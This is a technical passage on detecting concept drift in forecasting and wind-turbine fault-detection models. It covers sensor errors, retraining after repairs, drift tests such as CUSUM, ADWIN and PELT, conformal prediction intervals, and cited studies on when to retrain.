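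A turbine's control system records temperatures, speeds, power and wind conditions, usually as ten-minute averages. These records contain few faults, so engineers rarely have enough examples to train a model to recognise a failing bearing. Instead, they train a normal-behaviour model on healthy operation alone. A simple version predicts a bearing's temperature from wind speed, power output and air temperature. If the bearing is much hotter than predicted (a large residual), the software raises an alarm.

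In *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026) tested a more elaborate version on about 1,000 turbine-years of records from 136 offshore turbines. Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the signals into a smaller set of numbers and reconstructs each signal from them. It learns how healthy signals vary together, so it reconstructs healthy temperatures well, with an average error mostly below 1°C, and abnormal ones badly.

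The study's industrial partners supplied a list of 22 gearbox and generator failures. The researchers counted a failure as detected if abnormal readings were more than 1.25 times as frequent in the 90 days before it as in the first 30 days after the turbine entered service or last had a major repair. The model detected 20 of the 22, and in one case the signs began about 18 months before the generator failed. Most failures left a trace in the data, but the test did not measure how many false alarms an owner would have had to investigate.

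### What changes normal behaviour

Changes to a turbine's parts, sensors or control software can cause concept drift. A replacement bearing may run hotter or cooler than the old one, a recalibrated sensor gives a different reading at the same temperature, and a control-software update can change how fast the rotor turns in a given wind.

Wear also causes concept drift, but the owner wants to detect wear. An updated model should therefore treat a new bearing's temperature as normal and a worn bearing's as abnormal, even if both produce the same residuals.

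Letzgus (2020), in *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring*, examined 600 signals from 33 turbines over about two and a half years. A third of the signals, including more than half of those from gearboxes, had at least one change point, meaning a date when the signal's behaviour changed. One gearbox bearing ran clearly hotter after technicians replaced a cooling fluid during scheduled maintenance. On another turbine, a hydraulic fault made the oil temperature rise steadily. Letzgus attributes gradual changes almost entirely to faults, and abrupt ones to either faults or maintenance.

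### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose a healthy bearing's residuals are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 6°C. *Damage detection in operational wind turbine blades* (2021) uses this kind of limit for blade vibration. The table shows what happens if technicians install a new bearing and nobody updates the model.

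| Change after training | Average residual when healthy | Healthy readings above the limit | Readings above the limit when a fault adds 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0°C | 0.13% | 50% |
| New bearing runs 2°C hotter | +2°C | 2.3% | 84% |
| New bearing runs 2°C cooler | −2°C | 0.003% | 16% |

A turbine produces 52,560 ten-minute readings a year. The hotter bearing raises false alarms from about 70 a year to about 1,200, or about three a day. Technicians who get that many will soon question the model.

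With the cooler bearing, the model detects the fault in only 16% of readings instead of 50%. False alarms also almost stop, which looks like an improvement, and nobody can see the lost detection while the bearing is healthy. The owner may discover the problem only when a bearing fails without adequate warning, perhaps years later.

A faulty sensor can raise or lower residuals, including those of other parts. In one turbine that Chesterman and colleagues studied, a gearbox oil sensor started to read too high. The model then overestimated the normal temperature of a nearby bearing, so the bearing's residuals became too low. In another turbine, a sensor that read too low raised a bearing's residuals. Some sensor errors lasted for several years, partly because owners usually replace sensors only at scheduled maintenance.

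If the oil sensor in the example reads 5°C too high, and the predicted bearing temperature rises by 0.8°C for each degree of oil temperature, the bearing's residual falls by 4°C. The model then detects the same fault in only 2.3% of readings.

Chesterman and colleagues trained their model with half of its inputs randomly switched off, so that it could work without a faulty sensor. They tested it on 12 real sensor failures. When they switched off the faulty sensor's input, the residuals of the other signals mostly resembled those from normal periods. But someone has to identify the faulty sensor first, and slow sensor drift can look like wear.

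### A wind farm with no false warnings

In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) show that an absence of false warnings proves little. They used public data from 36 turbines in three wind farms and kept 13 for the final test. The test data contained 18 periods with a fault or other anomaly and 19 normal ones.

A counter rose by one for each abnormal reading and fell by one for each normal reading, but never below zero. The system issued a warning when the counter reached 72, the equivalent of 12 hours of continuous abnormal readings.

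| Method | Faults detected (of 18) | False warnings (in 19 normal periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, standard setting | 13 | 17 |
| Isolation forest, tuned on other turbines | 12 | 9 |
| Principal component analysis | 5 | 4 |

An isolation forest flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest. Principal component analysis works much like an autoencoder but uses only linear relations. Liu and colleagues set the alarm limit for their principal component analysis model on a later block of healthy data than the one they trained it on. This greatly reduced false warnings but also caused the model to miss most faults. At one farm, it classified 99.9% of readings from normal periods correctly and gave no false warnings, but missed all five faults.

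The study compared methods and alarm limits, not models before and after a repair, but a repair that lowers the residuals has the same effect as raising the alarm limit. According to the paper, operators often switch off unreliable detectors. That is a practical reason to limit false warnings, but the owner also has to measure missed faults.

Counters suppress isolated false alarms, but they can also prevent a warning when a fault produces only a weak signal. In the bearing example, if readings were independent, a fault that put half of them above the limit would trigger a warning after about five weeks on average. The warning would take about 18 hours with the hotter bearing, and the counter would almost never reach 72 with the cooler one. Real residuals often stay high or low for hours, so actual delays would differ.

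### Retraining after a repair

*Damage detection in operational wind turbine blades* concludes that engineers must retrain the model after every repair. But they then have little data from the repaired turbine, and collecting examples from every season may take a year.

Jonas and Meyer (2025), in *Fault Detection in New Wind Turbines with Limited Data*, tested how much a short training record changes a model's alarms. They had data from seven turbines of different types, each at a different wind farm. For six of them, they trained autoencoders on one to eight weeks of data and compared the alarms with those of a model trained on the turbine's full training record. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared alarms divided by the total number of alarms from both models.

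They also tried two ways of using data from another turbine. Fine-tuning takes a model trained on that turbine and continues training it on the few weeks of data available from the new one. Domain mapping leaves the other turbine's model unchanged and uses an additional neural network to convert the new turbine's readings into equivalent readings from the other turbine. The conversion has to preserve signs of faults, so the researchers trained the network to recover the original readings when it converted them back, and to convert readings from an idle turbine into readings that also show an idle turbine.

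| Data from the new turbine | Average agreement without transfer | Change with fine-tuning (percentage points) | Change with domain mapping (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | −10 | −5 |
| 1 month | 64% | +5 | +10 |
| 2 weeks | 51% | +9 | +17 |
| 1 week | 34% | +11 | +15 |

The changes are averages over 28 pairs of turbines. Borrowed data increased agreement when the new record was very short, but reduced it when two months were available. With two weeks of data, domain mapping changed agreement by between −31 and +49 points for individual pairs, and an owner would have no representative data with which to predict the result.

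In the one case that Jonas and Meyer describe in detail, the model trained on a month of data mostly raised too many alarms, probably because that month lacked some normal operating conditions. The scores measure agreement with another model, not detection of confirmed faults.

Results were better when the turbines came from the same farm. Roelofs, Gück and Faulstich (2024), in *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines*, used data from two offshore farms in the German North Sea. They trained a model on a year of data from one turbine, then adjusted it with one to three months of data from another turbine in the same farm. The adjusted models distinguished normal operation from other conditions about as well as, or slightly better than, models trained on a full year of data from the second turbine. Changing only the alarm limit was often enough. Training on several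 turbines at once did not improve the results.

The adjusted models lost some sensitivity that these averages don't show. When a problem in a cooling system made a sensor drift, they detected it later than the model with a full year of data, though still weeks before the repair. The model adjusted with two months of data was less sensitive than the one adjusted with one month.

Neither study tested a model on a turbine before and after an actual repair. For a repaired turbine, its own old model might be a better starting point than a neighbour's, since most of the machine is unchanged.

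### How a slow fault becomes normal

Frequent automatic retraining can remove the warning, even though it seems to solve the problem of repairs. Suppose a worn bearing becomes 0.5°C hotter each month. With a fixed model, the average residual reaches the 6°C limit after a year, and half of the readings are then above it.

If the software retrains the model every month on the previous three months of data, those data are on average a month and a half old on the day of retraining, so the average residual is only 0.75°C. It rises to 1.25°C by the next retraining, then drops back to 0.75°C. As long as the bearing keeps warming at the same rate, at most 0.9% of readings exceed the limit, however hot the bearing becomes.

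With a 12-month training window, the average residual would eventually vary between 3°C and 3.5°C, and up to 11% of readings would exceed the limit. The fault is visible because the retrained model lags behind the change in the turbine, the same kind of lag that caused forecast errors as rooftop solar grew.

For this reason, *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) rejects continuous adaptation and recommends updating a model only after detecting a change that calls for it. Manual checks become impractical at scale, because 1,000 turbines with about ten models each would have about 10,000 models to check.

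Automatic drift detectors are not yet an adequate substitute. In three years of data from 98 turbines, 43% to 74% of alarms from ten standard detectors did not match any change that four experts marked. Even a correct alarm does not show whether a repair or a fault caused the drift.

### Keeping faults out of the training data

One remedy is to exclude suspect periods from the training data. Chesterman and colleagues treated the 90 days before and five days after any outage of more than a week as unhealthy, and trained the model only on the remaining data from a single year that covered all seasons. This rule removes the final stage of a failure but may leave in data from earlier stages. For the generator whose decline began 18 months before it failed, about 15 months of abnormal operation would still count as healthy. The rule also cannot exclude data affected by a fault that has not yet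 caused an outage.

Letzgus developed software that searches past data for change points, so that engineers can train a model on a period without any. It correctly identified whether a signal contained a change point in more than 90% of cases. It could also automatically remove the most severe 60% of change points, and fewer than 4% of its detections were false. Gradual changes are harder to locate, a serious limitation because they are the most likely to be faults.

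To check the software, Letzgus first marked the change points by hand, using maintenance records, system logs and comparisons with at least five neighbouring turbines. The comparisons help distinguish the effects of a cold week, which affects the whole farm, from those of a worn bearing, which affects one turbine. If every turbine's temperatures shift on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. But turbines can also share a fault. At one farm, many of the temperature sensors on the motors that turn the blades had the same disturbance.

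Another option is to require human approval before a model retrains on new data. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a monitor for industrial equipment that adds new data to its record of normal operation only after an operator has labelled them normal. This prevents the monitor from learning to treat a fault as normal, provided that the operator recognises the fault.

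*TARD* (2025), also designed for industrial equipment, separates the settings that operators or control software choose from measurements of how the machine responds. It treats a change in settings as a new operating condition that the model should adapt to, not as evidence of a fault. This could help after a software update that changes a turbine's settings. The method would not identify a replacement bearing that runs cooler at the same settings, so the owner would still need the maintenance record to know when to update the model.

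## Detecting drift in a running model

A wind farm's owner can learn from a maintenance record that a turbine has changed, but not how inaccurate the forecasting model has become. Measuring that error requires comparing forecasts with actual outcomes, which may arrive late. Other evidence is available sooner but is less direct.

| What the operator watches | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it misses |
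|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Immediately | Broken sensors, conditions outside the training data | Concept drift |
| Predictions | Immediately | Implausible forecasts, disagreement with a second model | Concept drift |
| Residuals | Hours later for demand, months later for equipment failures | The error itself, whatever its cause | Errors in conditions that have not yet occurred |
| Known changes to the system | Often in advance | A new data centre, a replaced bearing, a line under maintenance | Changes that nobody records, and the size of the resulting error |

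An input monitor compares recent inputs with the training data, for instance by testing whether temperatures in both have the same distribution. It can raise an alarm before the first bad forecast, but it doesn't measure whether the change makes forecasts worse. Suppose hourly temperatures have a standard deviation of 8°C, and the monitor compares one recent year with three years of training data. If it treats the hours as independent, a difference of only 0.3°C between the averages is three standard errors, enough for an alarm, although it would hardly affect a forecast. The same monitor would miss the spread of heat pumps, which changes how electricity demand depends on temperature but not the temperatures themselves.

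Monitoring the predictions has the same weakness, because a fixed model gives the same forecast for the same inputs even when customers' behavior changes. Monitoring them is mainly useful for catching faults, such as software that replaces a missing temperature with zero.

Residuals show concept drift, but summer residuals contain no information about how demand responds to severe cold. Residuals also don't identify the cause of an error, so tracing the error to particular inputs, as in the mobile network study, is a separate task.

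### The CUSUM test

A single residual is weak evidence, so many detectors accumulate them. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test starts by standardizing each residual. It subtracts the average residual from a period when the model worked well and divides by the standard deviation from that period. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the reading differs from normal. The test then updates a running sum S:

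S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

The allowance of 0.5 keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum S. S never falls below zero, so a long period of low readings cannot offset a later shift. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects demand that is persistently below the forecast.

The table applies this to seven days at 5°C in the heat-pump example, where the average residual is 600 MW and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 500 MW.

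| Day | Residual (MW) | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +400 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | +900 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | +200 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | +1,100 | 2.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | +700 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 4.1 |
| 6 | +600 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 4.8 |
| 7 | +1,000 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 6.3 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single residual reached three standard deviations, a common limit for individual readings.

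If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the test detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average. When there is no shift, running both sums gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings, which is every 15 months for daily readings and every 19 days for hourly ones.

Small shifts take much longer to detect. By the same calculation, the heat pumps would trigger an alarm after about 26 days at 10°C, where the shift is 0.6 standard deviations. The alarm would take about 8 days at 5°C and about 3 days at −5°C.

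The standard deviation has to come from data outside the training set. A model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so one calculated from that data would be too small and cause extra false alarms.

### Why correlated errors cause false alarms

Hourly forecast errors are rarely independent. If the weather service fails to predict a cold evening, demand may exceed the forecast by 1.5 standard deviations for eight hours in a row. S then rises by 1 each hour and passes 5 in the sixth, although the relation between temperature and demand has not changed.

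Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.9 for neighbouring hours, 0.9² for hours two apart, and so on. The sum of 24 standardized errors then has a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 4.9 for independent errors. An alarm level of 5 is far too low for such data, and false alarms will occur more often than once in 465 readings.

One remedy is to monitor each day's average residual. In this example, the standard deviation of the daily averages is 0.71 times that of the hourly residuals, so a shift of one hourly standard deviation equals 1.4 daily standard deviations. The test detects a shift of this size in about six days. False alarms return to about one every 465 days if the daily averages are independent, which they may not be during a week of unusual weather.

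Another remedy is to subtract the predictable part of each error, here 0.9 times the error an hour earlier, and monitor the remainder. The remainders are independent, but after the first hour, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the errors moves them by only 0.23 of their own standard deviation, less than the allowance of 0.5. The operator would need a smaller allowance and would have to wait longer to detect the shift.

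Engineers can also keep the hourly readings and set the alarm level by resampling errors from a stable period many times, running the test on each sample, and choosing the level that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) recommends this calibration when the dependence between errors is uncertain. Engineers have to resample whole days or weeks, because shuffling single hours would destroy the correlation between errors that the alarm level has to account for.

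### Comparing older and newer data: ADWIN

Unlike CUSUM, which needs a fixed description of normal errors, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) builds its description from a window of recent readings. After each new reading, it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares the two averages. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, it drops the oldest readings and tests again.

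For readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the simplest version drops data when the averages differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

where n is the number of readings in the window and δ limits the rate of false alarms. With n₀ older and n₁ newer readings, m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). For 300 older readings, 100 newer ones and δ = 0.05, m is 75 and ε is 0.26. If the readings are absolute errors capped at 3,000 MW, the average error would have to rise by almost 800 MW. The version in common use also takes account of how much the readings vary, so it can detect smaller changes when they vary little.

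The length of the window shows how far back the errors resemble today's. It would shrink soon after an abrupt change like the French lockdown. With a gradual change, the window may stay long until the accumulated difference is large enough to detect. Correlated readings cause false alarms here too, because the formula assumes the readings are independent.

### Finding change points in a record: PELT

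PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) divides a complete record into segments. It chooses the change points that minimize

sum of the segments' costs + β · number of change points

The cost of a segment is commonly the sum of squared differences between its readings and their average. The penalty β prevents the method from adding a change point for every small fluctuation.

Suppose the residuals on eight days are 0, 100, −100, 0, 600, 700, 500 and 600 MW. As a single segment, they have a mean of 300 MW, and their squared deviations from it add up to 760,000. A change point after the fourth day gives each half its own mean and reduces the total to 40,000, so more change points could reduce it by at most 40,000. With a penalty of 100,000 per change point, PELT therefore finds exactly one.

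A long record has too many possible divisions to test separately. PELT works through the record from start to end, reuses the best division of each earlier part, and discards any date that can no longer be the last change point in an optimal division. This speeds up the search without changing the result. However, the most recent change point can move or disappear as new readings arrive, so PELT is better suited to choosing training data than to raising an alarm within hours.

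Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, used PELT, a method for detecting change points, to decide which training data to keep. They had 26,287 hourly readings from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, from 2018 to 2020. They ran PELT on the inputs, discarded all training data before the last change point, and retrained a small neural network on the rest. On the same later test data, the mean absolute error fell by 27%, from 0.2438 to 0.1777 on the study's scale, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.92.

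The paper's abstract reports a 44% lower error and a 39% higher R² for this network and building. The R² figure is impossible, since a 39% increase from 0.88 would be about 1.2 and R² cannot exceed 1. The 44% matches the network's result on a different data set of artificial interest rates. The 39% is close to a linear model's gain on the building data, but the researchers also gave that model extra inputs when they retrained it, so the gain cannot be credited to PELT alone.

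Pawar and colleagues compared PELT only with a model trained on the whole record, so even the 27% does not show that PELT chose a good date. Keeping only the latest few months might have worked as well. Pawar and colleagues also count seasonal changes in electricity use as correctly detected drift, but an operator who discarded data at each change of season would have no winter data left to train on when the next winter arrived.

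### Alarms only for harmful changes

Some changes do a model little harm, and some even improve its accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores both kinds. The user chooses a loss, which scores each prediction, and a tolerance. The model's risk is its average loss, and the test raises an alarm only if

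lower bound on risk in use > upper bound on risk before deployment + tolerance

The bounds allow for limited data. The upper one comes from a fixed test set, while the lower one changes as new outcomes arrive.

Suppose the loss is 1 on a day when the demand forecast is wrong by more than 3%, and 0 otherwise. The loss was 1 on 10% of 1,000 test days before deployment, so the upper bound on the true rate of such errors in that period is about 12%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the operator can be confident that the true rate is now above 17%. If the rate rises to 30%, an operator using a bound meant for a single check would need almost 50 days of data to establish that it is above 17%.

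Daily checks need a stricter bound, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every day on new data, would give about 18 false alarms a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks, so if the change stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever having a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. In their simulation, a conventional bound set for a 10% false-alarm rate soon exceeded that rate under continuous checking, while theirs did not.

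They also tested the method on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Of several distortions, only moving the digit within the image consistently did serious harm, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person. Judging the harm by how much the inputs appeared to have changed would have given the wrong answer.

The running average can delay an alarm when a model has worked well for a long time. If the rate of large errors was 10% for 300 days and then rises to 30%, the average since the start takes another 162 days to reach 17%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every reading and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. If each test has a 1% limit, the method guarantees only that false alarms come at least 100 readings apart on average. It also assumes independent observations and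 a loss with a fixed maximum, so hourly demand errors need preparation for this method too.

Two later methods need fewer observed outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the measured error with an estimate from a second model, trained to predict where the original model will be wrong. This can help when inputs move into conditions the original model handles badly. It would not detect the change caused by the heat pumps, because the second model also learned from the old relation and would predict the same error as before at each temperature.

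*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents one of a family of methods that correct such estimates with a few measured outcomes. Suppose the second model estimates that 12% of all cases have large errors. In a random sample that engineers checked, it estimated 14%, but the true figure was 20%. Adding the 6-percentage-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 18%. The correction can reveal concept drift if the checked cases include the conditions in which the relation changed.

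### Prediction intervals under drift

Operators can also monitor prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A simple conformal method sets the width from past errors. If 90% of recent errors were smaller than 820 MW, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 820 MW. This interval is reliable only while new errors resemble the old ones. The next table shows how often it would contain demand after heat pumps spread.

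| Temperature | Average residual (MW) | Days with demand inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15°C and above | 0 | 90% |
| 10°C | 300 | 84% |
| 5°C | 600 | 67% |
| −5°C | 1,200 | 22% |

Over the whole invented year, the interval contains demand on 82% of days instead of 90%.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the width after each outcome. It starts with the target miss rate α, here 0.1, and updates a working rate αₜ:

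αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The next interval is wide enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors.

With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 · (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. The next interval therefore covers 94.5% of past errors and widens from 820 to about 960 MW on each side. If the outcome had been inside the interval, the working rate would have risen by 0.005 to 0.105, and the next interval would have narrowed to about 810 MW on each side. It therefore takes nine hits to offset the 0.045 drop from one miss.

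Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target no matter how the system changes. With these settings, the share is within about 5 percentage points of the 10% target after a year of daily forecasts. But three misses in a row push the working rate below zero, and the method then gives an infinitely wide interval. Such an interval preserves the guarantee but does not help an operator decide how much reserve to hold.

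The guarantee also applies to the average over time, not to cold days separately. A constant width of about 1,020 MW would restore 90% coverage over the invented year, but the interval would contain demand on 96% of warm days and only 36% of the coldest. Adaptive conformal inference would widen the interval during a cold spell, but only after the first misses, and the following mild days would narrow it again.

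The method also does not correct the forecast itself. If demand always exceeds the forecast, the method widens the interval in both directions, although only the upper end was wrong. The operator still needs the signed residuals to see that the errors all run in one direction.

### Late and scarce outcomes

Methods that use measured errors can detect drift only after the actual outcomes are known. Metered demand is available within hours, but the mobile carrier in the earlier study had to wait 180 days to check each forecast. If a CUSUM test then needed ten daily readings, the alarm would come more than six months after the first bad forecast.

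Equipment failures reveal drift slowly because they come late and are rare. At the rates in the offshore turbine study, 100 turbines would have about two failures a year, and the model would miss one every five years. If drift halved the detection rate, the model would miss about one a year, and it could take several years to distinguish that from bad luck. Temperature residuals arrive every ten minutes, but they cannot directly show how many future failures the model will miss.

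Engineers sometimes have a limited budget for obtaining outcomes, for example by inspecting equipment or buying data, and have to choose which ones to check. Pyeon and colleagues designed a method for choosing them when drift affects only some conditions. It uses part of each day's budget to check conditions near those where the model made large errors, selecting each past reading with a probability proportional to its squared residual. For past residuals of £10, £10 and £20, the probabilities are one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds. The method uses the rest of the budget to look for new problems in conditions it has not checked recently.

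A chart then tracks an exponentially weighted moving average of the largest errors. Each day's value gets a fixed weight, typically 15% to 25%, and the previous average gets the rest. Like CUSUM, the average accumulates evidence from small errors.

Pyeon and colleagues tested the method on half-hourly British electricity prices. Their model predicted the day-ahead price from the time of day and solar power's share of generation. In 2020, more solar power generally meant lower prices. In 2022, during the gas shortage, that relation weakened or disappeared. The method could check only 8 of the 48 prices each day, and four of those 8 were near earlier errors. They set the alarm level using 1,000 resampled runs on the 2020 data.

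The method raised an alarm around 9 March 2022, and its results were very similar to those from checking all 48 prices. Checking eight prices at random missed this change and gave no alarm until August. The largest errors were at about 4 to 5 p.m., and random checks covered those hours less often.

This is a single case with a very large change. The scarcity of price data was artificial, since all the prices were public. The baseline year also included the pandemic lockdowns, and the comparison skips 2021, so the March alarm does not show when the change began.

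In simulations, Pyeon and colleagues changed the relation in 1% of the possible conditions and allowed 20 checks at each step, with one false alarm per 200 steps on average. Shifts of three standard deviations took about 16 to 19 steps to detect with the setting that concentrated most on earlier errors. Shifts of one standard deviation took 105 to 120 steps, not much sooner than the average false alarm. The method was still about 39% faster than random checks on average. For small, local changes, a report from someone who knows what has changed may be more useful than either method.

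### Separate charts for peaks, cold days and regions

When outcomes are plentiful, as they are for demand, an operator can check the forecast's errors separately for each condition. An overall average can hide large errors on the coldest days, as in the heat-pump example. Regional errors can also cancel. If a model underestimates demand by 300 MW in one region and overestimates it by 300 MW in another, the total is unchanged, but the forecast flows on the lines between the two regions are wrong.

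Each additional chart adds false alarms. If an operator runs 20 independent CUSUM charts on daily readings, and each averages one false alarm in 465 days, together they average one every 23 days. To return to one in 465 days overall, the operator would have to raise the alarm level on each chart from 5 to about 8. A shift of one standard deviation would then take about 16 days to detect instead of 10.

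The delay is worse for rare conditions. At −5°C, the heat pumps shift demand by 2.4 standard deviations, which takes about three cold days to detect at the lower alarm level and five at the higher one. The invented year has only ten such days, so at the higher level half of them would pass before the alarm.

The operator could accept more false alarms on the chart for cold days, where a missed change is most dangerous, and fewer on the charts for mild nights. It could also use one chart to track how residuals change with temperature, so that mild days also provide evidence about cold ones. This works only if the effect grows evenly as the temperature falls, which backup heaters might prevent.

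Charts for neighbouring regions are correlated. A misjudged weather front can trigger several at once, so false alarms come in groups, and alarms in many regions on the same day are weaker evidence of drift than the same number of independent alarms would be.

### NIST on monitoring deployed AI

There is no generally accepted standard for these choices. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review based on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The review found that practitioners lack trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and tools, and that it is often unclear what to measure. It lists drift detection among the unsolved problems and the best frequency of checks among the open questions. It does not prescribe a test or an alarm level.

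Monitoring can be divided into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Drift in a demand forecast belongs mainly to the first area. A broken data feed could belong to the second but produce similar residuals.

The review concentrates on generative AI, though it notes that its concepts also apply to other kinds of machine learning. Gauci's legal commentary *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (2026) highlights two of the difficulties the review raises: reliable outcomes to compare with a system's output are scarce, and there is no standard method for detecting drift in systems that can give different answers to the same input. Demand forecasting is easier in both respects, because the meters supply an outcome for every hour and a trained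 forecasting model normally gives the same answer to the same inputs. A fault-warning model for turbines also normally gives consistent answers, but it lacks a similar supply of outcomes.

Workshop participants said it was unclear what an organisation should do with the information once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Their comment applies to grids and turbines as much as to chatbots.

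## Retraining, fallback and what authorities ask of operators

A drift alarm shows that a model's errors have changed, but the right response depends on the cause. Engineers first need to rule out bad data, such as readings from a faulty thermometer. If a sensor is faulty, they have to repair it and correct the readings already stored, or the next version of the model will be trained on the bad data.

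If the data are sound, the quickest repair is to add a correction to the model's output. In the heat-pump example, the forecast is about 250 MW too low on average over the year. Adding 250 MW every day would make the forecast 250 MW too high on the 165 warm days and leave it 950 MW too low on the coldest days. A correction of 60 MW for each degree below 15°C would remove the error, but someone has to find that pattern first.

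Retraining works when recent data show how the system behaves after the change, under the conditions that matter. It is the wrong response when the change is a developing fault, since a retrained turbine model may learn to treat a worn bearing as normal. If engineers can measure what changed, they can add it to the model's inputs. A demand model that includes the number of heat pumps can still learn from a cold winter ten years ago, because the data show how few heat pumps were installed then.

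Sometimes none of these repairs is possible in time. The errors may be too large to tolerate while engineers look for the cause, or the change may be so recent that there are no data to learn from. The operator then has to stop using the model and rely on something else.

### How much of the past to train on

A model trained on a short window of recent data adapts quickly to change, but a long window is more likely to include rare weather. Suppose that, as heat pumps spread, the extra demand for each degree the temperature falls grows by 12 MW every year. A model trained on the last ten years learns a figure that is on average five years old, so it underestimates the extra demand by 60 MW per degree. At −5°C, 20 degrees below the point where heating begins, its forecast is 1,200 MW too low.

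| Training window | Forecast error at −5°C on the day of retraining (MW) | Chance that the window contains no severe winter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 120 | 80% |
| 3 years | 360 | 51% |
| 5 years | 600 | 33% |
| 10 years | 1,200 | 11% |

No window in the table is good on both counts. Giving recent days more weight helps in ordinary weather, but the few severe days in the record, which are the most important for the model, may all be old and so get little weight. Engineers can instead estimate the shape of each effect from a long record and adjust its size with recent data, as the Kalman filters did in France. This method assumes that the response to severe cold changes in proportion to the response to mild cold. Adding the number of heat pumps as an input avoids that assumption if the record contains cold days from years with different numbers of heat pumps.

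### How often to update

*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of retraining for heat load forecasts on a district heating network in Munich. The network, which heats buildings from a central plant, was expanding and served 11 buildings by the end of the record. The researchers trained eight forecasting methods on data from 2020 and used them from 2021 to 2024. They compared models that were never retrained with models that were retrained on the preceding year of data whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. The table gives the root mean square error as a percentage of the average heat load, averaged over the eight methods.

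| Year | Drift alarms | Never retrained | Retrained after alarms | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 26 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 27 | 22.9% | 19.7% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 31 | 20.7% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

The benefit of retraining grew as the original training data aged, but it did not follow the number of alarms, which was highest in the year with the smallest benefit. Of the eight methods, two built from decision trees improved most, and the error of one fell from 30.0% to 19.3%. These two methods cannot extrapolate, which is probably a handicap on a growing network. Two other methods became less accurate with retraining.

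The detector raised an alarm about every ten days on average, so retraining after each alarm was close to retraining on a regular schedule. Spoek and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule, so their results support retraining but do not show that the detector's alarms were well timed.

*AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) compares updating a model after an alarm with updating it on a fixed schedule, using records of computing demand at the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is a neural network that forecasts the next four minutes. In the alarm method, it gets one small update when its recent average error exceeds its average error on earlier validation data. The paper puts the computation at 20% of what updating at every step would take, but in the main tests on machine data the model updated at 36 to 42 of 301 steps, or 12% to 14%. The 20% is a setting for the share of machines counted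 in the reported computation. It does not reduce the actual computation, because each update uses data from all the machines.

The researchers created most of the drift artificially, for instance by multiplying the measurements by 1.5 halfway through the test. The table shows the mean absolute error for some of the tests, on the study's normalized scale. "Machines" and "containers" are two data sets.

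| Test | Never updated | Updated every 8 steps | Updated after alarms | Updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, sudden artificial change | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Machines, gradual artificial change | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| Containers, sudden artificial change | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Machines, no artificial change | 0.165 | not reported | 0.163 | 0.159 |
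| Containers, no artificial change | 0.031 | not reported | 0.031 | 0.014 |

With artificial drift, retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on the eight-step schedule in all four container tests, but the schedule was slightly better in three of the four machine tests. ADWIN, the detector that compares older and newer readings, raised no alarms in these eight tests.

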